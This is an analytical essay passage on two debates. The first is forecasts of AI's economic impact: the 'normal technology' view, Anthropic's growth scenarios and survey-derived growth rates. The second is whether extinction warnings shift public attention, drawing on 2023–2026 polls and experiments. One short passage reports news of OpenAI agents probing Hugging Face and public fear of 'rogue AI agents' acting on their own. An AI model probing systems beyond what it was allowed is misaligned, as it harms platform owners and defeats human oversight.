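*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, surveyed employees of several leading AI companies, who have the same interest. Their median forecast for American economic growth was 2.5% a year, the same as the median among economists, superforecasters, policy researchers and the public. If owning shares in AI companies or choosing to work for them led people to expect an economic upheaval, these employees should have forecast a larger change than the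 other groups did. Experience and selection together probably explain most of the gap at Anthropic, but nobody has yet separated their effects.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, would not be surprised that economists and AI company employees expect such ordinary growth. Their long essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, became the standard sceptical answer to the company heads. O'Donovan and colleagues later used its title to describe what AI researchers think.

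Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" technology, a term they also apply to electricity and the internet. They mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, rather than a new species or an independent superintelligence, and that it will change the economy over decades. Many readers mistake "normal" for "unimportant", but someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view could still put AI at 8 on Silver's scale, or even at 9 given enough time.

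Their argument depends on separating three things that people often run together when they speak of AI progress:

- Invention produces new methods and more capable models.
- Application turns a model into a product that works reliably for a particular purpose.
- Adoption is the spread of those products, as people and organisations change how they work in order to use them.

Invention can be very fast, and most AI news is about it. Standard tests measure invention, but Narayanan and Kapoor think they are a poor guide to usefulness. The easier a task is to turn into a test, the less it tends to resemble real work. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored well on the American bar exam in 2023, but lawyers' daily work doesn't consist of answering exam questions.

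Application is slower because developers have to learn from how products perform in the world. Self-driving cars impressed people in demonstrations many years before any company could sell rides without a driver. Making the cars reliable in rare situations was difficult, and engineers could only find those situations by driving, first a little and then more as the safety record allowed. A better algorithm shortens this process, but developers can't skip it when mistakes can kill people.

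Adoption is the slowest, since habits, contracts, training and laws have to change. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals had used. When independent researchers tested it, it missed two-thirds of cases. Hospitals that have been through this are right to be careful. Institutions still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods for many decisions with serious consequences, such as who gets bail.

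This is why Narayanan and Kapoor think electricity is the right comparison. Factories gained little from the dynamo until owners reorganised them around it, and a better dynamo would not have helped much. If AI is similar, better models will not bring its effects forward by many years.

One objection is that people took up chatbots much faster than electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates the speed. According to a survey they cite, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. Because trying a chatbot costs nothing, the number of people who have tried one is a weak measure of how much work has changed.

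The rest of the essay deals with more advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people owe most of their power to technology and institutions, and that AI will add to it as long as people remain in charge of AI. They doubt that AI could greatly outdo trained people with good tools at some tasks, because the task itself limits how well anyone can do. Elections and wars, for example, are hard to forecast because they depend on chance. They therefore expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results.

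Anthropic's experience provides some support for this, as the company has adopted AI about as thoroughly as any company could. CTB with Zhou Zhou reports that the share of employees' interactions with AI devoted to managing it rose from 10% to 22% in half a year, and that the company's AI agents spend 80% of their time waiting for a person to reply. Meetings took up 20% more time. The employees had become the bottleneck, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But output per person also rose within months, far faster than the forty years that factories needed.

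### The replies

The most important reply is that AI research can advance without waiting for slow adopters such as hospitals. Scott Alexander, writing in July 2025 with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress, argued that an AI company can invent a method, apply it and adopt it itself. The company has every reason to remove obstacles, no patients to protect, and staff who like new tools. Unlike electric motors, AI might also help design better versions of itself. If it speeds up AI research, invention could speed up greatly while the rest of the economy hardly changes, and the AI that eventually reached the economy would be far more capable than today's.

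Alexander also doubted that institutions slow adoption as much as the essay assumes. Doctors and lawyers had begun to consult chatbots without waiting for a hospital or firm to approve. This weakens the comparison with the factory, where workers couldn't bring in their own dynamos. The comparison is less weakened for the deepest changes, since a doctor who uses a chatbot still works in the same hospital under the same rules.

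Narayanan and Kapoor answer that research has its own bottlenecks, because it requires experiments, which take computing power and time, and many useful discoveries require data from outside the laboratory. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle this. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code shows that AI has greatly sped up one part of the work, but it doesn't necessarily mean the company is learning eight times as much, and Anthropic redacted the most informative evidence about its research speed.

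In a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, the two camps agreed that AI short of a strong form of AGI would be a normal technology, and that strong AGI, if built and deployed in the near future, would not be. They also agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet. On this account they disagree mostly about whether and when strong AGI will arrive, and "normal technology" describes only AI short of that level. This condition makes the view easier to defend, but a reader who expects AGI soon can accept most of the argument and still agree with Hassabis.

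*Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* gives a different reply, from someone who usually argues that AI's near-term effects are exaggerated. It accepts that regulation, politics and bottlenecks will slow AI down, but only "for a while". Each past invention could do only certain jobs, so workers who lost one job moved to another. The essay predicts that AI will eventually adapt to new work faster than people can retrain. It compares this to a virus, which dies out if each patient infects 0.9 others but can spread through the whole population if each infects 1.1.

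In the essay's example of how AI might get round the usual obstacles, ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and build copies of themselves. Their number doubles every year for ten years, then every six months for another ten, reaching ten trillion by 2075. On Ceres they face no planning delays and displace no workers. The arithmetic is right, but the example assumes that machines can reproduce an entire industrial economy without human help, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute.

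Readers of the essay also raised objections. One said that AI doesn't seem to improve by adapting. For example, when his father wanted to transcribe a lot of handwritten documents, one model produced only gibberish, and users could do little to train it for the job. A newer model later did it well enough to be useful. He also pointed out that world output has grown at a fairly steady percentage rate since 1950, although the essay's graph makes it look as if growth is still speeding up.

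The results of 2026 are mostly evidence about invention. A machine that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis makes it harder to argue that AI will remain just a useful research assistant, but Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about what happens after an invention. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run economic forecasts also differ mostly because experts disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon it would arrive.

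### What the comparisons mean in growth rates

Economic growth is a rough way to compare these claims, since it leaves out war, freedom and most of what makes life good. But it replaces words such as "bigger" and "faster" with numbers that people can dispute. If something multiplies output by M over T years, the average annual growth rate is M^(1/T) − 1.

Hassabis's remark is compatible with growth in output per person of anything from 7% to well over 27% a year, and he may not have had growth in mind at all. Historians' estimates imply that output per person in Britain roughly doubled in the century after 1760, growing about 0.7% a year, which is slow by modern standards. Ten times that speed means a doubling in ten years, or 7% a year. If the increase is also ten times as large, output per person rises elevenfold in ten years, or 27% a year. If "the Industrial Revolution" instead means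 the whole rise in living standards over the past two centuries, about twentyfold in the United States, ten times the speed alone means 16% a year. Amodei has been more specific, and suggested in his January essay that sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year might be possible.

Anthropic's economists made their own translation in September 2026, as Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, reports. They described three scenarios for the American economy in 2030:

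| Scenario | Historical comparison | Share of tasks done with AI | Gain in output by 2030 | Average growth, 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | The internet | 4% | 1.6% | 2.4% a year |
| Substantial | The internet and electricity at once | 12% | 8.3% | 4.0% a year |
| Extreme | None | Nearly a third | 32% | 9.3% a year |

The gain is the difference from an economy without AI, which would grow by about 2% a year. The growth rates follow from the output levels Brown gives for each scenario. In the extreme scenario, growth keeps rising and reaches 15% by the end, according to Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026). The scenarios leave out recessions, political resistance, advances in robotics and any catastrophe caused by AI.

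Most economists expect far less. Karger and colleagues compare their respondents' median forecast of 2.5% annual growth with typical forecasts by government agencies and private firms, which are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The respondents were optimistic by professional standards, but the company heads expect an increase much larger than half a percentage point. Over 25 years, growth at 2.5% would leave the economy about 13% larger than growth at 2.0% would.

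The economists among them gave, on average, a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even "moderate" progress meant that AI could do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. They still expected slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure to keep economic growth close to its usual rate.

Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if progress was rapid, with AI better than people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The economists' growth forecast rose only to 3.5%, and that of the experts as a whole to about 4%. The US economy grew that fast after the Second World War. Many of these economists evidently think that machines could surpass people at most things without making the economy grow faster than it did then.

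Other economists disagree with them, some expecting less growth and others more. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu, who calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most of the tasks it can take over are worth little or are hard to automate reliably. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave about even odds that growth would become explosive by 2100 if AI could substitute broadly for human labour.

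The growth figures attributed to Anthropic's staff and the public are much higher than the economists', but they were calculated from survey answers rather than forecast directly. Sacher and colleagues asked people about AI's abilities, how widely people would use it, how far it would work without supervision, how much time it would save and how quickly displaced workers would find new jobs. They then put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. According to Park, the median result for growth in 2030 was 17.1% among 1,093 staff and 5.4% among 3,259 adults.

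| Forecast for the United States | Growth a year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Typical long-run forecast | 1.7% | 41 years |
| Typical medium-run forecast | 2.0% | 35 years |
| Median of each group asked by the Chicago Fed paper | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 20 years |
| US adults, from Anthropic's model | 5.4% | 13 years |
| Anthropic staff, from Anthropic's model | 17.1% | 4.4 years |

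The table includes two growth forecasts for the general public. The median member of the public forecast growth of 2.5% when asked directly. Anthropic's model gave a figure more than twice as high, based on a second sample's beliefs about AI. The two samples answered at different times and the second was an opt-in panel, but the public's views on AI probably didn't change enough to explain the gap. The model seems to predict faster growth than people would expect from the same beliefs.

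The same thing has presumably happened to the staff's figure. Employees of AI companies also forecast 2.5% growth when Karger and colleagues asked them, whereas the model derived 17.1% from the answers of Anthropic's staff. Some of that difference could be real, since the Chicago Fed paper appeared in March 2026, before most of the year's advances, and its respondents came from several companies. But 17.1% exceeds even the growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario, and nobody knows how many of the staff would endorse it if they saw it. A better survey would show people the growth rate their answers imply and let them revise either the answers or the rate.

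People may be wrong to resist the model's conclusion. Someone who believes AI will do most office work in a quarter of the time ought to expect a large rise in output. They may predict 2.5% growth only because growth has always been close to that. Or they may sense obstacles the model leaves out, such as the slow reorganisation Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

CTB with Zhou Zhou says that an economy doubling every four and a half years has never occurred. That is true of the world as a whole, but official statistics show that American output grew by 17% to 19% a year from 1941 to 1943, as the country mobilised for war. Government orders drove that growth by putting idle factories and millions of unemployed people to work. Growth that fast in peacetime, driven by a technology and lasting more than a few years, would be new.

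A modest growth forecast is also compatible with a very large claim about history, as long as the claim sets no deadline. If AI raised growth from 2% to 3% a year for a century, the economy would end up about 2.6 times as large as it would have been otherwise, though no single year would look remarkable. That is a bigger gain than the Industrial Revolution brought the average Briton in its first hundred years. An economist who forecasts 3% could therefore accept Anthropic's 2023 comparison and reject only its claim about the coming decade.

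Even if AI speeds up growth, most people may not notice an improvement. In Brown's extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. The economy is 32% larger than it would be without AI, but 45% of the larger economy is almost exactly 60% of the smaller one, so workers as a group would earn no more than if AI did not exist. Nearly 12% of the workforce would be unemployed.

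## Whether claims of historic importance change public attention

Even false claims about AI's place in history could matter politically if they change what the public focuses on. Political scientists call an issue's prominence in people's minds its salience, and usually measure it by asking people to rank the issue against others. Salience differs from importance and approval, since someone with strong views about AI can still vote based on food prices.

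Agenda-setting is the theory that news coverage affects which issues people think important, whatever their opinions on them. The best-known early evidence comes from the American presidential election of 1968, when Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked a hundred undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues. How often voters named an issue closely matched how much coverage it had received. But journalists may have covered what their readers already cared about, so later researchers edited television news programmes and showed different versions to different people. Those who saw more stories about a problem came to rate it as more important.

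For a claim of AI's historic importance to change public attention, the press has to cover it, and people have to think about AI more, become more worried or hopeful about it, and then rank it higher as a political issue. The last step matters most to campaigners. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that when few people rank an issue highly, officials and lobbyists mostly decide policy without the public. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants voters to demand stronger regulation of AI.

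### The letter and the statement of 2023

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading scientists and company heads, that put "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

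The press covered both heavily. Trippenbach and colleagues think the statement got more public and media attention than any other warning of its kind up to late 2025, but it is harder to show that the statement made people worry.

The share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival rose by ten percentage points in 2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), which linked the rise to the statement. YouGov had asked the question for six years by then without seeing such a jump, even after the head of Google said in January 2018 that AI was more profound than fire. That claim evidently didn't alarm many Britons. But the 2023 warnings came just after millions of people had tried ChatGPT, and the British figures can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the product.

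American polls provide slightly better evidence because one was taken before the statement and another after it. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) asked another 1,989 adults on 20 November, the figure was 43%. Six months of headlines about extinction had produced no lasting rise, and the small fall is only just larger than chance would explain. However, the April poll came less than two weeks after the open letter, so respondents may already have been alarmed, and there is no comparable figure from before ChatGPT.

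Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the letter, the statement and the British government's AI safety summit that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, who had been talking to a chatbot, and the lawsuit that followed. This suggests that news of one death led more people to look for information than years of warnings about human extinction. The evidence is weaker than it looks because search charts usually scale everything to the highest point, so a big spike in 2025 would make any interest in 2023 look tiny. People who have just read an article about extinction may also feel no need to search for it.

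The level of concern in such polls means little by itself. In another 2023 poll, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. More people were concerned when asked about several specific causes, including AI. AI researchers' answers to AI Impacts showed a similar inconsistency. People will therefore express more fear of extinction in a poll that names AI than they would unprompted. Only changes in the answers to an identical question are good evidence of whether worry is growing.

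### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Within days a former colleague, a senior safety researcher, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) names CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios among the outlets that covered the story. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk also called for slower development, while President Trump dismissed the talk of extinction.

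Public First soon polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico, between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

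At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38% of all adults were very concerned. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly.

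All this looks like a country that has just been frightened. The earlier readings make it much less clear.

| Subject | Earlier reading | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI destroying humanity | 53% "somewhat" or "very" likely (October 2025) | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Speed of AI | 57% too fast (early 2026) | 64% too fast |
| Pausing development | Just under two-thirds in favour (October 2025) | 48% in favour |
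| AI in daily life | 55% more harm than good (March 2026) | 53% more harm than good |

The 53% for October 2025 comes from a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, which SmarterArticles describes. It can't be compared directly with Politico's 63%, because someone who sees a "moderate risk" of a disaster need not think the disaster likely. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in early June 2026 said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Public fear surely didn't halve between October and June and then more than double by September, so small differences in wording like these have large effects on the results.

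There is also little evidence of a rise in the share of people who say AI is moving "too fast". The earlier figure comes from *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-leaning firm. In that survey, 15% of respondents said they weren't sure, and 67% of those with an opinion thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC's answers leave almost no room for people who weren't sure, so its 64% should be compared with the 67%, which shows no rise.

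The polls on pausing AI development differ too much to show whether the warnings backfired. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) found just under two-thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. The institute wrote the 2023 letter and had a reason to want a high figure. Politico found 48% in favour of a pause after about a week of alarming news, but it offered the benefits of further development as the alternative. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options, and 30% wanted to stop development until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% chose to slow down. People who would accept either stopping or slowing down could count as supporters of a pause in one poll and not in another.

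Quinnipiac's question about daily life is the only one in the table that the same pollster repeated, and the answers hardly changed. The share expecting more harm than good had already risen by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who were angry about AI also rose before September, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Neither question is about extinction, so September's warnings may have increased fear of it without affecting these answers.

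### Liberals and conservatives

The best evidence on fear of extinction is YouGov's original question, which it was still asking in September 2026. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from YouGov, reports that 61% of liberals were concerned by then that AI would end humanity, up from 42% in 2023. The share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

People probably judge a warning about AI partly by who makes it and who rejects it. If hearing the warnings were enough to make people worry, conservatives should have become more worried too, unless hardly any of them heard. Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, treats AI as an economic priority and rejects a slowdown, which gives his supporters a reason to discount the danger and his opponents a reason to take it seriously. Party views of AI have changed. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans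 were confident that AI would act in the public interest, according to Rutgers. In a poll of 18 to 21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

The division is narrower on policy. Labow reports that 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats think AI is developing too fast. In Politico's poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, which is more than one would guess from the president's remarks.

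Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful. Distrust doesn't necessarily make a warning less frightening, though. Hearing that AI might kill everyone could easily worry a person more if they already think the speaker is reckless than if they trust the speaker.

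### Why the timing proves little

Even a clear jump in September would not show that the warnings caused it, because AI systems' actions had also been causing alarm. On the day The Express Tribune published the Politico results, it also carried a story about OpenAI agents that had probed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two months before a major hack. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to warnings about "rogue AI agents". No pollster asked respondents whether the warnings or the incidents had affected them more, and people who had read about both could not have answered reliably.

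Pollsters also choose their questions because a subject is in the news, so there are many polls from just after a warning about AI and very few from just before one. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI are snapshots, and that comparable long-run data are rare.

A survey already under way on 8 September would be more useful, because people who answered on the 7th and the 10th would have been asked the same questions and differed mainly in what they had heard. If the later group were noticeably more worried, the news of those days would be the obvious explanation, though the survey still couldn't separate the effect of Coxon's resignation from that of other events that week.

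### Where AI ranks among political issues

Survey respondents can say they worry about AI and also call everything else important, unless they are asked to rank their concerns. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also thought it highly important to limit environmental harm and to grow the economy.

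Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation. The survey covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland.

Blue Rose Research ranks issues using maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Respondents see a few issues at a time and pick the most important, and usually the least important too. The pollster then uses many such choices to place every issue on one scale. In Blue Rose's March 2026 deck, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen more in the past year than any other. The firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), made for a climate coalition, ranks AI 30th of 40.

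Newspapers and campaigners could quote the poll's rankings selectively. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* correctly reported that AI ranked above guns, climate change and abortion, but 28 other issues ranked above AI. An issue can rise many places after a small change in opinion if many others have nearly the same score, and it can pass climate change because people are thinking less about climate change. A rank alone doesn't distinguish these cases from a real surge of interest.

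*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, objects that the Blue Rose deck is a messaging document for the Democratic Party. The deck's last slide does measure which messages about AI win votes for Democrats. The objection is persuasive for some of the policy questions, such as one that makes people choose between help for workers and letting companies "profit while eliminating jobs in the US". It matters less for the ranking, because that question only asked which issue was the most important facing America.

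AI was also a minor issue in other rankings from 2026. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three main concerns at the November midterm elections, while 93% named inflation, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Democratic and Republican staff hardly differed. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) reports that in July registered voters most often named economic subjects as the one issue they most wanted to hear candidates discuss.

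Jain's June poll shows most clearly that voters can fear AI without treating it as a leading political issue. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI off their list, so only about 2% thought it likely and listed AI. Voters who expected extinction were therefore barely more likely to list AI than everyone else (about 7%, compared with 5% or 6%).

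Many of the 27% may not have meant it, since ticking "likely" is easy and people who thought they had a real chance of dying this way might be expected to care more. But Americans behaved much the same way in 1946, when half said they weren't worried about the atomic bomb. Someone who expects extinction in sixty years, or who thinks no politician can prevent it, could sensibly vote on other issues. Jain argues that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change fast. Jain cites abortion, where polls gave little warning of how much the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans in 2022.

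The polls taken after the September warnings don't show whether AI became a higher priority for voters before the midterms. The AP-NORC poll, the closest of them to the vote, compared goals within AI policy but didn't compare AI with other issues such as health care or inflation.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

If public attention is limited, a warning about extinction might draw it away from harms that AI is already causing. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this along with a Washington Post article in which critics accused researchers of fixating on one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others. Britain's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations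 Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. A scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that AGI might draw attention because vivid stories about it are easy to tell, which doesn't mean that it poses the greatest risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea with three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 3,000 participants (half of them British), and the third had 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to human existence, one about its present harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the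 New York Times so that the style would be consistent.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms (such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs) and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi thought this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. The second experiment therefore asked about likelihood within ten years and about impact, and the third asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings.

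| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential risks (1 to 5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| Capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Figures in bold are statistically significant after an adjustment for the number of tests. Without this adjustment, three or four of the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi registered in advance would look significant by chance at the usual threshold.

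The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously. The rise of 0.28 is equivalent to roughly one reader in four moving up one step on the five-point scale, a modest effect, but one produced by only five headlines. If the warnings had distracted people, the figures in the other three rows should have been negative. Five of those six figures are positive, and the first study found a significant increase in concern about present harms. Reading about one danger from AI apparently makes people slightly more suspicious of AI in general.

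The exception is a fall of 0.42 in how serious people thought the impact of present harms would be. It narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051), and if real, it would have been the distraction that critics describe. Hoes and Gilardi tested for it again in the larger third study and found a small rise instead. The average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, which could be due to chance. People in every group still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

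*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this as evidence for the claim in its title. It notes that Hoes called the existential threat "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so any bias she had would presumably have favoured the critics.

The experiments refute one version of the argument, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about biased software. But participants could give every danger a high rating, whereas newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction and leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Participants also answered straight after reading, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted until the next day, or how three years of such headlines would affect people.

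Showing that extinction gets a lot of coverage is not enough to support critics' institutional argument. One version of that argument is that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, which then drew resources away from present problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then gave people more reason to fear advanced AI. The paper also notes that companies already worry about present harms that could damage their brands. But it accepts that some distraction is possible when people discuss only future systems and explicitly play down what current ones do.

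Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show whether a neutral claim of AI's importance changes what people attend to. Their frightening headlines were about danger, and none of their groups read simply that AI would matter more than electricity or the printing press.

### Jobs, electricity bills and the end of the world

Many people have more immediate reasons to think about AI. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about job losses, including his own. He could picture driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points from a year earlier, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Polls have not recorded as fast a rise in fear of extinction over a similar period.

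Data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on, bring AI to the attention of people who may never use a chatbot. The Star reports that electricity costs, water use and noise were the main complaints. Nearly six in ten Americans expect data centres to raise their energy bills, according to Climate Power (2026), a group that campaigns for clean energy. Opinion also depended heavily on the power source, with Americans opposing data centres that run on fossil fuels by 16 points and supporting those that run on clean power by 25. Ortutay and Sanders say data centres had become prominent in major races before the midterms. Voters can blame a local official for a power line or a planning permit more easily than for the fate of humanity.

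Trippenbach and colleagues tested which of these subjects would move people to act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set. The sets were drawn from 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

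The test compares messages only with one another, so even the lowest-ranked message could make people more likely to write to their representative than no message at all. Choosing a message in a survey also isn't the same as writing the letter. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly received message could lower the theme's average a lot. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of a message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, and without it the theme's average was about zero. Existential risk might also have done better with different wording. Still, the result fits the earlier search figures, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite in support of the same strategy.

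Personal use explains less than jobs or data centres. Rutgers found that 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it, close to the 50% among all Americans. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 51% used AI for research, but only 21% trusted what it told them most or almost all of the time. Regular contact with AI must make people think about it more often, but it doesn't seem to determine whether they worry.

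During 2025, YouGov found that a growing share of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, while a shrinking share thought it would cut jobs in their own industry. At least in that period, something other than their own job prospects was making people more afraid of extinction. When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. That 33% is too large a group to dismiss as people whose real concern is their electricity bills.

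Few Americans had lost a job to AI by early 2026, but in the Blue Rose surveys 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose one to it within a year. Only 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year for any reason. As with extinction, naming AI made the outcome seem more worrying, even though the broader question also covered job losses caused by AI. These fears can't all come from experience, and many people have presumably heard forecasts like Amodei's warning, early in 2026, of an "unusually painful" disruption to the job market, which is part of a claim that AI will be a turning point in history.

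Campaigners already combine claims of historic importance with warnings about people's own jobs. One advertisement in the Blue Rose deck opens with the claim that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and continues, "The biggest change in human history is here." It warns viewers that their own jobs are at risk, then promises guaranteed work, health care and housing. Among more than a thousand videos that Blue Rose tested, those combining AI with this sort of economic populism raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The tests measured political support rather than attention to AI, and viewers may have been responding to the promise of free health care. Researchers could test whether the sentence about human history adds anything by showing the full advertisement to one random group and a version without that sentence to another.
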